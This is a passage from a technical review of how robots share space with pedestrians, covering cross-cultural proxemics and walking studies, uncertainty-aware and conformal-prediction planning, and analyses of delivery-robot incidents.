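People often come closer to robots than the survey's figures for strangers suggest. Lehmann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people stopped an average of 57 cm from a robot in one and between 25 and 52 cm in another. They also cite an average of 51 cm between two humans. In experiments like these, people usually walk up to a stationary robot, so they control the approach. They may want more room when the robot moves instead.

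In *SensHRPS* (2025), Lehmann and colleagues summarise research in which taller or more human-like robots often got more space, but they also cite a study that did not confirm an effect of height. Their own robot was 58 cm tall and raised to eye level. A personal zone scaled to its height would have run from 16 to 42 cm, but people stopped 48 cm away on average. In an earlier experiment with the same model on the floor, people stopped about 50 cm away when it stood and 35 cm away when it sat. Posture may therefore matter more than raising the robot to eye level, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

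*Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* describes two studies in which people rated their comfort as a robot passed them on different sides and at different distances. They were less comfortable when it passed behind them than in front, especially if it looked human. A planner that draws a circle around each person ignores this difference, so it may send the robot close behind a man at a noticeboard, where he can't see it coming.

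How close people come to a robot also depends on the robot's manner and their experience with it. In *Come Closer* (2023), participants stood nearer to an introverted robot than to an extroverted one. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites research in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions and then settled on a steady distance. If that also happens on pavements, a delivery company that measures people's preferences in its first week will get distances too large for regular customers, though about right for tourists.

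Because there are so many other influences, comparing countries requires using the same robot in the same situation. *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey that asked 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina how a robot should approach a group of people. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinians answered much like Americans, although under Hall's division they should have stood out. Participants generally agreed that the robot should stay out of people's intimate zone. The samples were small, and nobody met a robot. Stratton and colleagues used real robots in two countries, but a different one in each.

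### Walking in single file

Walking experiments avoid the problem of stated preferences, because researchers can film what people do. Chattaraj, Seyfried and Chakroborty (2009), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Fundamental Diagram Across Cultures*, had groups in India and Germany walk round a loop 17.3 m long and too narrow for overtaking. The groups ranged from one person to 34. The researchers timed everyone over the same 2 m stretch and fitted a straight line to the results:

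h = a + b × v

This is a rearranged form of the single-file speed formula from the discussion of crowds. Here h is the length of path available to each person, v is their speed, a is the space they take up when the line has stopped, and b is the time gap.

*Experimental examination of the alleged influence of cultural differences* (Bilintoh and Zhang, 2022) later similarly compared Ghana and China, using a 25.7 m loop with up to 60 people. The paper gives three different lines for Ghana on this loop. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

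| Group | a | b | Speed with 1 m per person | Speed with 0.6 m per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.22 m | 0.89 s | 0.88 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| Germany | 0.36 m | 1.04 s | 0.62 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| China | 0.29 m | 1.04 s | 0.68 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| Ghana, first line | 0.31 m | 1.14 s | 0.60 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Ghana, second line | 0.36 m | 0.95 s | 0.68 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Ghana, third line | 0.36 m | 1.06 s | 0.61 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

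With 0.6 m of space per person, the Indian group moved nearly twice as fast as the German one. A robot that used German data to predict movement in an Indian queue would greatly overestimate how much people slow down. But when people walked alone, their average speeds were almost the same, at 1.27 m/s in India and 1.24 m/s in Germany. The difference appeared only when space was tight, so it matters mainly in queues and packed corridors.

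It is less clear that culture caused the difference. All the Indian participants were men, whereas the German group included women. Chattaraj and colleagues found the differences in a and b statistically significant. But their test treated 139 Indian and 170 German measurements as independent, even though the same people passed the camera more than once and each had to match the pace of the person in front. The test is good evidence that these two groups walked differently, but with only one group per country, it can't establish that Indians and Germans in general do.

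*Properties of pedestrians walking in line* (2011) adds French data and reports weak cultural differences. In all three countries, when people were less than a metre apart, their speed increased linearly with the distance between them.

The Ghanaian comparison is weaker still. Bilintoh and Zhang conclude that Ghanaians need more minimum space than the Chinese and suggest culture as one possible reason. Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which of their lines is used. The difference is 1.3 standard errors with the first line, below the usual threshold of 1.96, but 3.5 with the second and 4.1 with the third. According to the second line, the two groups would walk at the same speed if each person had a metre of space. The groups also differed in age make-up, and age affects walking speed.

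A robot can estimate a and b where it operates without knowing the cause. It can measure a speed and a distance for each person in a moving queue, and a few minutes of measurements should be enough to fit a line. The result would reflect the people in that queue, whatever their nationality, age or amount of luggage.

### Crossing a road in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a predictor trained in one country works in another. It used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who had crossed the same virtual street. Participants wore a headset and physically walked or ran across a space of 9 m by 8 m. Virtual cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 s between them. Each person crossed 60 times, 15 of them alone, 15 with a zebra crossing nearby and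 30 alongside virtual pedestrians.

| Away from zebra crossings | Germany, median | Germany, middle half spans | Japan, median | Japan, middle half spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before crossing | 9.5 s | 5.3 s | 12.7 s | 10.1 s |
| Gap accepted when alone | 6.5 s | 3.0 s | 6.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Walking speed | 1.43 m/s | 0.29 m/s | 1.48 m/s | 0.28 m/s |

The people in Tokyo were somewhat more cautious than those in Saarbrücken. They waited longer, let more gaps in traffic go by and accepted slightly larger gaps on average, although the median accepted gap was the same. They were also less influenced by another pedestrian's risky crossing. When a virtual pedestrian stepped into a 4 s gap, the median accepted gap fell to 5.5 s in Saarbrücken but stayed at 6.5 s in Tokyo. Even so, the countries' medians differed much less than individuals did within either country. Median waits differed by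 3.2 s, while the middle half of waits in Tokyo spanned about 10 s.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict which gap a person would take and what path they would walk. These are the average errors for people in Tokyo:

| Where the model was trained | Gap taken | Path, predicted before stepping out | Path, predicted on stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.04 s | 0.67 m | 0.42 m |
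| Germany | 1.05 s | 0.95 m | 0.46 m |

The German model predicted gaps almost as accurately in Japan as in Germany. This may be partly because it didn't distinguish sharply between people. The middle half of its predictions for Germans spanned 1.5 s, while the middle half of the gaps they took spanned 3.0 s. A model that predicts similar gaps for most people will transfer well between two countries with the same median gap.

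Path predictions transferred much worse when the model had to make them in advance. Nearly all the extra error came from people who crossed directly instead of using the zebra crossing. For them, the error doubled from 0.68 to 1.38 m. Most of the extra error disappeared when the model also knew how far away the cars and the zebra crossing were at the moment the person stepped into the road. Knowing where someone steps out apparently makes up for most of what the model doesn't know about local habits, although an earlier prediction would be more useful to a car.

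Zhang and colleagues also compared four main ways of using data from both countries. They trained a separate model for each country, trained one model on all the data, gave a pooled model each person's country as an input, or ignored the country and used software to sort the recordings into groups of similar behaviour. For predicting gaps, sorting by behaviour gave an average error of 17.5%, against 17.9% with the country label, a difference of 0.02 s that is too small to matter to a driver. Sorting helped more with predicting paths, where the error fell from 0.73 m with the country label to 0.65 m with three groups. Simply pooling all the data worked best for predicting who would use the zebra crossing.

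Real differences between German and Japanese pedestrians may be larger or smaller than those measured, because the car was virtual and couldn't hurt anyone, and because one city can't represent a country. The comparison between the models is more reliable, since both used the same recordings. In that comparison, country labels added little information beyond what the model got from pedestrians' behaviour.

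### One distance, one per country or one per person?

An engineer can give the robot the same passing distance everywhere, set one for each country, or let the robot learn one from the people it meets.

Keeping the same distance everywhere is easy to test and treats everyone alike, but it isn't culturally neutral. A robot that keeps 1.2 m from everybody applies one group of Americans' habits to the rest of the world. Where people stand closer together, it will also wait for gaps that people there would not leave.

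A setting for each country gives the robot a better starting point if the data are good. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) cites some experimental evidence that people respond to such adjustments. American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more and worked with it more effectively when it followed their own culture's norms. Because country settings risk stereotyping people, Bruno and colleagues want robots to use national information only for a first guess and then correct it for the individual.

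One of their imagined examples is Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. The robot uses its information about Greek culture to guess that she might like a respectful form of address, and asks whether it should call her Kyria Maria. She says yes. If it had used the setting for Britain, where she has lived for 55 years, it might not have asked. But in the same scene the robot hugs her before asking her anything. National averages are a reasonable basis for deciding what to ask, but a poor one for coming closer without asking, because a wrong guess could then lead to an unwanted touch rather than an awkward moment over a name.

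How the robot decides which culture applies also matters. If it uses the average for its town, it treats everyone there the same. If it instead sets its distance by guessing each person's origin from their face or clothes, it is profiling them, and it will often be wrong about people like Mrs Christou.

Learning from the individual can replace the national average surprisingly fast. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, the spread was about 11 cm between people and 5 cm for the same person. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the best estimate of someone's usual distance after a single observation gives that observation a weight of

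11² ÷ (11² + 5²) = 121 ÷ 146 ≈ 0.83

and the average for the population a weight of 0.17. Suppose the robot's national average is 20 cm too high. Before it meets anyone, its guesses are off by 20 cm on average. After it has seen a person choose a distance once, the wrong average adds only about 3 cm to its estimate for that person.

The calculation suits a robot in an office or a care home, which meets the same people every day. A delivery robot may meet a pedestrian only once, for four seconds, and must act before it has seen her choose anything. It can still learn from how people on that street generally behave, but those who dislike the robot most may cross the road to avoid it and so be missing from its data on passing distances. The robot would then learn mainly from people who don't mind it and infer that it can pass everybody more closely.

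The best choice is probably for the robot to start with a cautious local average and adjust it to the people present, but never come nearer than a fixed minimum unless someone invites it or there is no other way past. Country data would then matter most at the start, before the robot has adjusted. The minimum protects people if the robot learns the wrong distance, and the 2014 survey suggests that people in three quite different countries would accept a minimum at the edge of the intimate zone.

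### When closeness means something different

Distance also affects how a robot interprets people. Suppose a company tunes a robot in a town where people rarely come within half a metre of it. Out of every 1,000 people who pass, 10 mean to bother it. Six of those 10 come within half a metre, and so do about 20 of the other 990. The robot therefore estimates a 23% chance (6 in 26) that a person who comes that close means to bother it, and its designers have it back away.

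The company then sends the robot to a town where people stand closer together. The town has just as many troublemakers, but 30% of everyone else also comes within half a metre, because that is how people queue there. The true chance that someone this close is a troublemaker is now 6 in 303, or 2%. The robot still uses 23%, so it retreats from hundreds of ordinary customers as though they were hostile.

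A guide robot could make the opposite mistake if it approaches and speaks to anyone who comes within half a metre. In the first town, 50 people in 1,000 want directions, and 40 of them come that close, along with 19 people who don't want directions. The robot is therefore right about two times in three. In the second town, 40 people who want directions also come that close, but so do 285 who don't, so the robot is right only about one time in eight. It might, for example, approach a woman who is standing nearby only because she is queuing for the lift.

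If she steps back, a robot that assumes people will cooperate may infer that she is letting it pass and drive into the space she left.

Either robot can correct this just by tracking what share of people come within half a metre, without knowing anyone's nationality. If that share jumps from 3% to 30% on the day the robot moves to another town, local habits are a far more likely explanation than a tenfold increase in troublemakers or lost visitors.

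## Can a robot tell that it has misread someone?

A robot that mistakes a queue for a crowd of troublemakers can discover its error over a day by counting how many people come close, but one that misjudges a single walker has only a second or two. That is rarely long enough to work out what she is doing, but it may be long enough to notice that she keeps doing things that are unlikely under its human model. The robot can then widen its forecast or slow down.

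### Lowering β after a surprise

Engineers usually fix β, the Boltzmann model's rationality parameter, in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead have the robot estimate β while it watches someone walk. A low β normally describes a person who chooses badly, but they take it as a sign that the robot's model doesn't fit this person well. For example, a robot that can't detect a spill would estimate a low β for a woman walking around it, even though she is behaving sensibly.

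Suppose the robot knows that a woman is heading for the far end of a hall. Its model assigns a penalty of 0 to a step towards her goal, 1 to a sideways step and 2 to a backward step. The robot considers two values of β. If β is 3, the probability of a sideways step is e⁻³ ÷ (1 + e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.047. If β is 0.2, it is 0.33, about seven times as high.

Most people walk fairly directly, so the robot starts by giving β = 3 a probability of 90% and β = 0.2 a probability of 10%. Then the woman steps sideways. The robot multiplies each probability by how likely the step was under that value, which gives 0.9 × 0.047 ≈ 0.043 and 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.033. Dividing each result by their sum lowers the probability of β = 3 to about 56%. A second sideways step lowers it to about 16%.

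| | Probability of β = 3 | Next step towards goal | Next step sideways | Next step backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% | 8% | 3% |
| After one sideways step | 56% | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| After two | 16% | 49% | 28% | 23% |

The forecast now spreads over much more of the floor, including places behind her that the robot had almost ruled out.

The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. A step towards the goal is only 2.4 times as likely under β = 3 as under β = 0.2, so the woman has to take five such steps before the robot is 90% sure again. After a long stretch of ordinary walking, however, the robot is slow to lose confidence. If she had taken twenty steps towards the goal before the first sideways one, it would take about ten sideways steps to bring the robot to even odds. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities slightly closer to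 equal after each observation, so that old evidence gradually counts for less.

### How well it worked

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone crossing the same room. They compared a drone that estimated β from about ten possible values with two drones that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, estimating β made little difference. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two. When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three drones kept about the same distance from them, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

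The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, which is true of people in recordings. Lu and colleagues tested their 2026 version, which estimates β and the goal together, with a real robot and up to five people in a 9.6 m by 5.4 m room. People often adjusted their movements to the robot, which made them harder to predict. The forecasts also covered most of the free floor, so the robot was too cautious. The researchers solved this by adding the assumption that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. That frees the space around people who are chatting, but it also makes the robot overconfident about a man at the kerb who is about to set off. There were still some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real people.

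Widening a forecast doesn't always make a robot more careful. Fisac and colleagues' drone rejected any position where the probability of a collision was above 1%. The room was 3.66 m square, and a collision meant that the drone was inside a 30 cm square centred on the person. If the forecast made the person equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, the chance of a collision at any one spot would be 0.3² ÷ 3.66² ≈ 0.7%, so the drone could fly anywhere. Enlarging the square to 37 cm, to allow for errors in the drone's own steering, would raise the chance to just over 1%, and the drone could fly nowhere.

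The drone also judged each path by its riskiest single moment, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Ten moments with a 1% risk each can add up to nearly 10%, although the drone replans often and can change course before most of them arrive.

### A margin made from past errors

Conformal prediction sets an error margin from past errors so that it holds at a chosen rate. It gives the robot a region to stay out of, so the forecast can't become so thin that every spot seems safe. It also works with any predictor, including neural networks that have no β to estimate. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to robots among pedestrians. For a margin that holds 90% of the time, an engineer would:

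1. Set aside some recorded walks and keep them out of the predictor's training.
2. Run the predictor on each walk and measure how far off it is at a given time, such as 2 s ahead.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply the number of walks plus one by 0.9, round up, and take the error at that place in the list.
5. Draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast, and have the robot stay clear of it.

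With 99 walks, the radius is the 90th smallest error. If a new walk comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The 90% chance holds however bad the predictor is, because larger errors produce larger circles.

A stricter margin needs more data. At 95%, the engineer needs at least 19 walks, because with fewer the required place is past the end of the list and the circle becomes infinitely large. To cover all twelve steps of a forecast at once, Lindemann and colleagues' method divides the permitted 5% of failures among the steps, which leaves about 0.4% for each and requires at least 239 walks. The circles also grow for steps further ahead, and the researchers acknowledge that the planner may then find no path at all, which is the freezing robot problem.

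### What is guaranteed, and for whom

The guarantee is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. If each repetition used newly recorded walks and a new pedestrian, the pedestrian would be inside the circle at least 90% of the time. This requires the new walk and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Walks drawn independently from the same distribution meet this requirement. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements don't change how people walk.

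A margin can meet its average coverage target while often failing for one group. Suppose children are 5% of the people a robot meets, and its circles cover adults 97% of the time. Adults then contribute 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15 percentage points to overall coverage. To reach 95%, the robot needs only 2.85 points from children, which requires a coverage rate of just 2.85 ÷ 5 = 57% for them. It would meet its target even if 43% of children walked out of their circles.

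An engineer could calculate a separate margin for children if the robot can recognise them, but there may not be enough recordings. The Toronto dashcam dataset on which predictors seemed to do worse with children contains only about 17 of them. With one error per child, a finite margin at 95% requires at least 19 children.

The assumption that people ignore the robot is also doubtful. Suppose a robot collects its recordings while driving slowly and keeping well away from people. People hardly react, so the errors are small and so are the circles. With small circles, the robot drives faster and passes closer, and people start to dodge it, but the recordings contain no dodges. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their robot starts with a radius large enough to be safe,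 drives for a while and measures the errors. Before it changes its plan, it adds an allowance for how much the change could alter people's paths. If the errors so far justify a radius of 0.8 m and the new plan could shift people by up to 0.3 m, the robot uses 1.1 m.

This preserves the guarantee if researchers know the limit on how strongly people react. In a simulation, they can calculate it from the equations that move the pedestrians. For real people they would have to estimate it, and a startled person may jump further than anyone in the recordings. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a robot that instead alternates between planning its path and recalculating the margins for that plan. The robot balanced efficiency and consideration well in simulation, but the paper leaves for later work what the robot should do when no plan fits.

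### Margins that change as the robot drives

Other systems correct the margin during the drive. To keep people inside the margin 90% of the time, the robot might enlarge it by 9 cm whenever a person ends up outside and shrink it by 1 cm whenever they stay inside. These changes balance out when one forecast in ten misses.

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested margins of this type among 20 simulated pedestrians in an area 12 m square. A predictor's errors often lie mostly along one direction, so they replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch that way. They then changed how the crowd moved, so that people crossed the robot's route in streams or merged into a narrow space. These are the average shares of forecasts that the margins covered, with a target of 90%:

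| Crowd | Forecast | Circles | Ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | One step ahead | 77% | 81% |
| Crossing | Two steps ahead | 73% | 79% |
| Merging | One step ahead | 83% | 87% |
| Merging | Two steps ahead | 85% | 88% |

The ellipses covered more than the circles and took up 60% less floor, but neither shape reached the target. At one moment in the crossing crowd, coverage fell to 52% for the circles and 74% for the ellipses. Coverage fell short partly because the researchers capped the size of the margins, which they acknowledge gives up the guarantee.

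In crowds like those in its training, the robot with ellipses collided in 2% of runs. In the crossing crowd it collided in 21% of runs, compared with 27% for an earlier system that used circles. The crossing test was severe, because people walked at about 1.8 m/s and the robot's top speed was about 1 m/s. Still, the margin can only grow after people have walked out of it. Even a margin that averages 90% coverage over a whole trip can have most of its misses in the few seconds when the crowd changes, which is when the margin matters most.

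Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, therefore aim for a guarantee at every time step. The guarantee depends on how much the data drift from one moment to the next, which they say is difficult to calculate. It also doesn't ensure the same level of safety over a whole encounter. Their simulated robot acts ten times a second, so a head-on encounter of up to 8 s can involve 80 steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being safe and failures were independent, all 80 steps would be safe only 45% of the time.

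### Recognising an unfamiliar walker

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not forecast people's movements, in which case there is no forecast error to measure. Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger!*, give such a policy a separate network that scores how unpredictable each pedestrian is. To train it, they simulated people who followed a standard collision-avoidance rule with varying amounts of random movement mixed in. The network learned to estimate this randomness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a person's recent movements. The robot then lost reward for coming within 20 cm of a fully predictable person, and this distance grew by 10 cm for every 0.1 increase in the score.

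Pohland and colleagues tested the policy in 100 simulated scenes with pedestrians who followed three different sets of rules:

| Version | Collisions in total | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 153 | 74% |
| Trained among erratic people | 39 | 85% |
| Also given the unpredictability scores | 84 | 75% |
| Also rewarded for keeping away from unpredictable people | 28 | 87% |

Adding the scores without training the robot to act on them more than doubled the collisions. Recognising unpredictable people helped only when training also taught the robot how to respond to them. Keeping a larger distance from everyone didn't work either, because the robot often ran out of time.

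"Unpredictable" here means different from the simulated people used in training. Those people never stood still, so in a small test with a real robot, the policy treated people who stood or stopped as unfamiliar and kept further away from them. Yet someone standing to read a notice is probably the easiest person in the corridor to predict. This mistake does little harm in an open hall, but Pohland and colleagues note that extra distance is less useful in tight spaces, where the robot may have no room to move away.

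Differences between the predictions of separately trained networks can also reveal unfamiliar behaviour. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) uses three networks. Each predicts a person's position and a variance, which measures how far from that position the person might be. The total uncertainty is the average of the three variances plus the variance of the three predicted positions.

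For example, suppose each network gives a standard deviation of 0.3 m, or a variance of 0.09 m². If all three predict that the woman will stay in the middle of the hall, the total variance is 0.09. If one predicts the middle and the others predict 0.6 m to her left and 0.6 m to her right, their disagreement adds 0.24, making the total 0.33. The 0.09 represents ordinary variation in how people walk, which more training data would not remove, while the 0.24 suggests that the networks were trained on too few examples like her.

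Nayak and Eskandarian's planner uses only the total, so it responds the same way to a familiar but variable walker as to an unfamiliar one. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a walker is familiar, because networks trained on the same recordings of adults may all make the same wrong forecast for a child.

### Everywhere a person could be

A robot can avoid guessing intentions by planning for everywhere a person could physically reach, a region engineers call the reachable set. If the only limit is a top speed v, the set after t seconds is a circle of radius v × t. The calculation doesn't need goals, β or recorded walks, and it covers both the boy who wants to block the robot and the woman looking for the lift.

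A robot that guards against everywhere a person could go leaves itself less space to move. In Li and colleagues' crossing crowd, a person moving at 1.8 m/s could reach anywhere in a circle of 0.6 m² after one quarter-second step and 2.5 m² after two. The average area of these two circles is more than four times that of the ellipses. After 3 s, the circle for just one of the 20 people covers 92 m², nearly two thirds of the 144 m² area. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call guarding against every permissible path overly conservative.

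The idea is more practical for a slow robot, because it only has to look ahead for the time it takes to stop. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the corridor robot takes 1.8 s to stop from 1.5 m/s. To stop before a person running at 3 m/s could reach it, it would have to react when they were about 7 m apart. At 0.3 m/s, it could wait until they were 1.9 m apart.

Even a reachable set depends on an assumed top speed for people. If an engineer chooses 2 m/s, a child who runs faster will leave the set. The set also protects only people the robot has detected. Pohland and colleagues describe earlier systems that use zones of physically plausible movement, sized according to whether the person is a child or an adult. Like Pu and colleagues' safety margins, these zones rely on a correct guess about age.

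Robots can combine worst-case and probabilistic reasoning. Fisac and colleagues use worst-case analysis for the drone's own steering errors, whose physical causes they can model, and probabilities for the person's movements. Lu and colleagues suggest adding reachability methods to their robot to reduce near-misses. A robot might plan its route around the paths people are likely to take, and check the worst case only over the second or so it needs to stop.

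### What should a doubtful robot do?

A robot usually responds to doubt by slowing down or keeping further away, and either can stop it from doing its job. Gonzales and colleagues compared a robot that made no allowance for prediction errors with one that used a fixed margin and one that adjusted its margin to the situation:

| Margin | Collisions in a crowd | Reached goal in a crowd | Collisions head-on | Reached goal head-on |
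|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
| Adjusted | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

In the head-on test, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot failed to reach its goal in 86 of 100 runs. In the crowd, the fixed margin led to more collisions and more failures than the adjusted one, perhaps because a robot that can't get through spends longer among people. The robot that adjusted its margin had few collisions, but it still violated its own safety limit in the crowd at a rate of 53%. The limit was a distance of 1 m, so most violations were uncomfortable rather than dangerous.

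A robot with an uncertain prediction therefore needs a specific fallback action, and it has to check that the action is safe. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the controller. The robot first plans a movement that makes good progress, then checks it against the conformal margins. If the plan fails this check, the robot checks a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or braking while turning. If they all fail, it brakes anyway and records that no action passed.

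The guarantee limits how often, in the long run, the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the chosen failure rate plus the share of the trip when the robot had lost track of a person or had no approved action. If the failure rate is 10% and such moments make up 15% of the trip, the limit is 25%. Including these moments is an unusually open way to account for cases the mathematics doesn't cover, but it makes the guarantee weakest in crowds where people disappear behind one another.

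In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. Against an oncoming crowd of eight, CoCoNav took 39 s to cross. A rival method that treated its oversized margins as absolute limits took 102 s and never arrived within the time limit. However, Guo and colleagues ran each setting only ten times, and a robot that collides in one run out of five would still complete ten runs without a collision about one time in nine.

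The check works only if the list contains an action that suits the place, and waiting doesn't suit the narrowest part of a corridor. The right action also depends on what the person wants, which the robot can't infer from a low β. If the woman who took two sideways steps was avoiding a spill, the robot should give her room and carry on. If she is going to a door that isn't on its map, it should keep the door clear. If she is coming over to ask for directions, it should stay where it is. All three cases produce the same 16%. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence as a cue to re-estimate the rest of the model, but the robot can find the right explanation only if an engineer has included it in the model. Until the robot finds it, it will probably just slow down.

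## What has gone wrong with robots in public places?

When a robot stops because it is unsure, the people around it have to work out what to do next. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory, but the evidence from public places is mostly video, news reports and company statements, which show how encounters go wrong much better than they show how often.

### What people do to keep robots moving

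Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, for six hours in a large European airport and picked 40 episodes to study closely (*Walking with Robots*, 2026). The robots mostly avoided collisions, but partly because passengers and cleaners helped.

In one episode, a couple and a mother with her child were walking across a hall towards a robot. The robot could probably have cleared their path before they arrived, but it stopped in the middle of it. The people stopped too. After a few seconds they walked round the robot, one group on each side, and it then set off into the mother's new path. She had to pull her child almost into a run to get past. The researchers call this the halting problem, in which people can't tell whether a stopped robot is giving way or stuck.

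In another case, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second of three people queuing at a café. The man in front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled. The second person widened the gap further, but the robot turned away and went round the end of the queue, where the third person had to move again. In total, the three people made at least five movements to let the robot pass.

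The robot could have predicted these people's positions nearly perfectly, because people in a queue mostly stand still. But it also needed to infer that they were queuing and that the gap led only to the counter. Similarly, a robot cleaning outside some toilets drove between a couple and their luggage, forcing them to grab their bags, and then stopped in front of the door.

A robot was cleaning an empty floor at a departure gate when a plane's passengers came through and surrounded it. A cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. The airport knows when planes land, so a timetable might have helped this robot more than a better predictor of human intentions. The cleaners already rely on timing, since they prefer to run the robots at night.

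Brown and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. They chose episodes that seemed noteworthy, including some that went smoothly, so 40 episodes in six hours doesn't measure how often trouble occurs. They also walked near the robots with cameras, which may have affected how people behaved. The study is still good evidence that these misunderstandings happen in ordinary service.

In the field studies of delivery robots that Brown and colleagues review, from Europe, the United States and South Korea, people also repeatedly cleared space for the robots and adapted to their movements. Passers-by in Tallinn, Estonia, freed robots stuck in snow. A company that counts completed deliveries would record such a trip as a success, even though the robot might not have arrived without help.

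### Six incidents and their causes

News reports cover a different set of failures, because they usually follow an injury, damage or a striking video. The table sorts six incidents involving the delivery companies Starship, Coco and Serve Robotics.

| Place and date | What happened | Cause | Who gives this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Hollywood, September 2025 | A robot got in the way of a man on a mobility scooter, then stopped, and he hit it | Misread intention | Serve |
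| Chicago, 22 March 2026 | A robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter | Failed detection | Serve |
| Chicago, 24 March 2026 | Another robot hit a bus shelter | Failed detection and operator error | Coco |
| Chicago, 31 August 2026 | Several robots blocked a pavement | Fleet error | Coco |
| Tallinn, 26 October 2026 | A robot crossed on a red light, and bus passengers fell when the driver braked | Misread signal | Starship |
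| Tempe, Arizona, autumn 2023 (lawsuit reported in 2026) | A robot allegedly reversed into a woman and knocked her down | Not established | – |

Only the first is clearly a failure to infer what a person intended. Such failures may be more common than this suggests, because news outlets report broken glass but not a mother hurrying past a cleaning robot. In the five cases with a stated cause, the company that ran the robot gave the cause, and it has both the best data and an interest in how the public interprets them.

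### The robot and the mobility scooter

Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter on 12 September 2025 when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly swerved into his path. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), Serve concluded that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them "instead caused the robot to impede their way". When the robot sensed Chaney close by, it stopped completely, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney was accelerating to get round it and ran into it.

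This resembles two pedestrians who keep blocking each other as they both try to make room. Serve's statement is fairly strong evidence of a misread intention because the company was admitting a fault in its own system. But it doesn't show whether the robot predicted Chaney's path incorrectly or predicted it correctly and chose a poor way to yield.

Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* reports that Chaney said the robot then backed into him. Serve denied that the robot reversed, according to Suggest.

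The collision shows a weakness in stopping as a fallback. Suppose a scooter is travelling at 1.5 m/s, and its rider takes 1 s to react and then slows by 1.5 m/s every second. He travels 1.5 m before he starts braking and another 0.75 m before he stops, or 2.25 m in all. If a robot cuts in 1 m ahead of him and stops, he hits it before he starts braking. The distances would be similar for someone on foot, but a walker can turn sideways or step aside, while a scooter can only steer in a curve.

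Chaney said the robot's movements "seemed really intentional" because it blocked him wherever he went. Some online commenters, judging from his own movements, accused him of hitting the robot on purpose to get a payout. He denied this and said he only wanted to get where he was going.

### A robot that changed direction

In the Arizona case, the woman, rather than the robot, may have made the reasonable prediction. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University. NBC News' *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes her lawsuit against Starship, which alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. She alleges a spinal fracture. According to the university's police report, she had a cut on her arm, and the robot drove away and then reversed a second time.

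If her account is right, Perez was using something like the constant-velocity model. The robot had just crossed her path, so she expected it to keep going and walked through the space it had left. Her lawyers say it suddenly changed direction. A legible robot would have given some sign before reversing, such as a pause or a sound.

It is unclear why the robot reversed. Its sensors may have missed her, it may have detected her and predicted that she would stop, or it may have changed route without checking what was behind it. Starship gave the police video from the robot, which might help explain what happened.

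Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told NBC News that Arizona law requires a human operator to monitor each delivery robot remotely. An operator could help when a robot is stuck or cannot interpret its surroundings, since a person can often tell what is happening. Monitoring would help much less when a robot starts to reverse with somebody right behind it, because the operator would have only about a second to prevent a collision.

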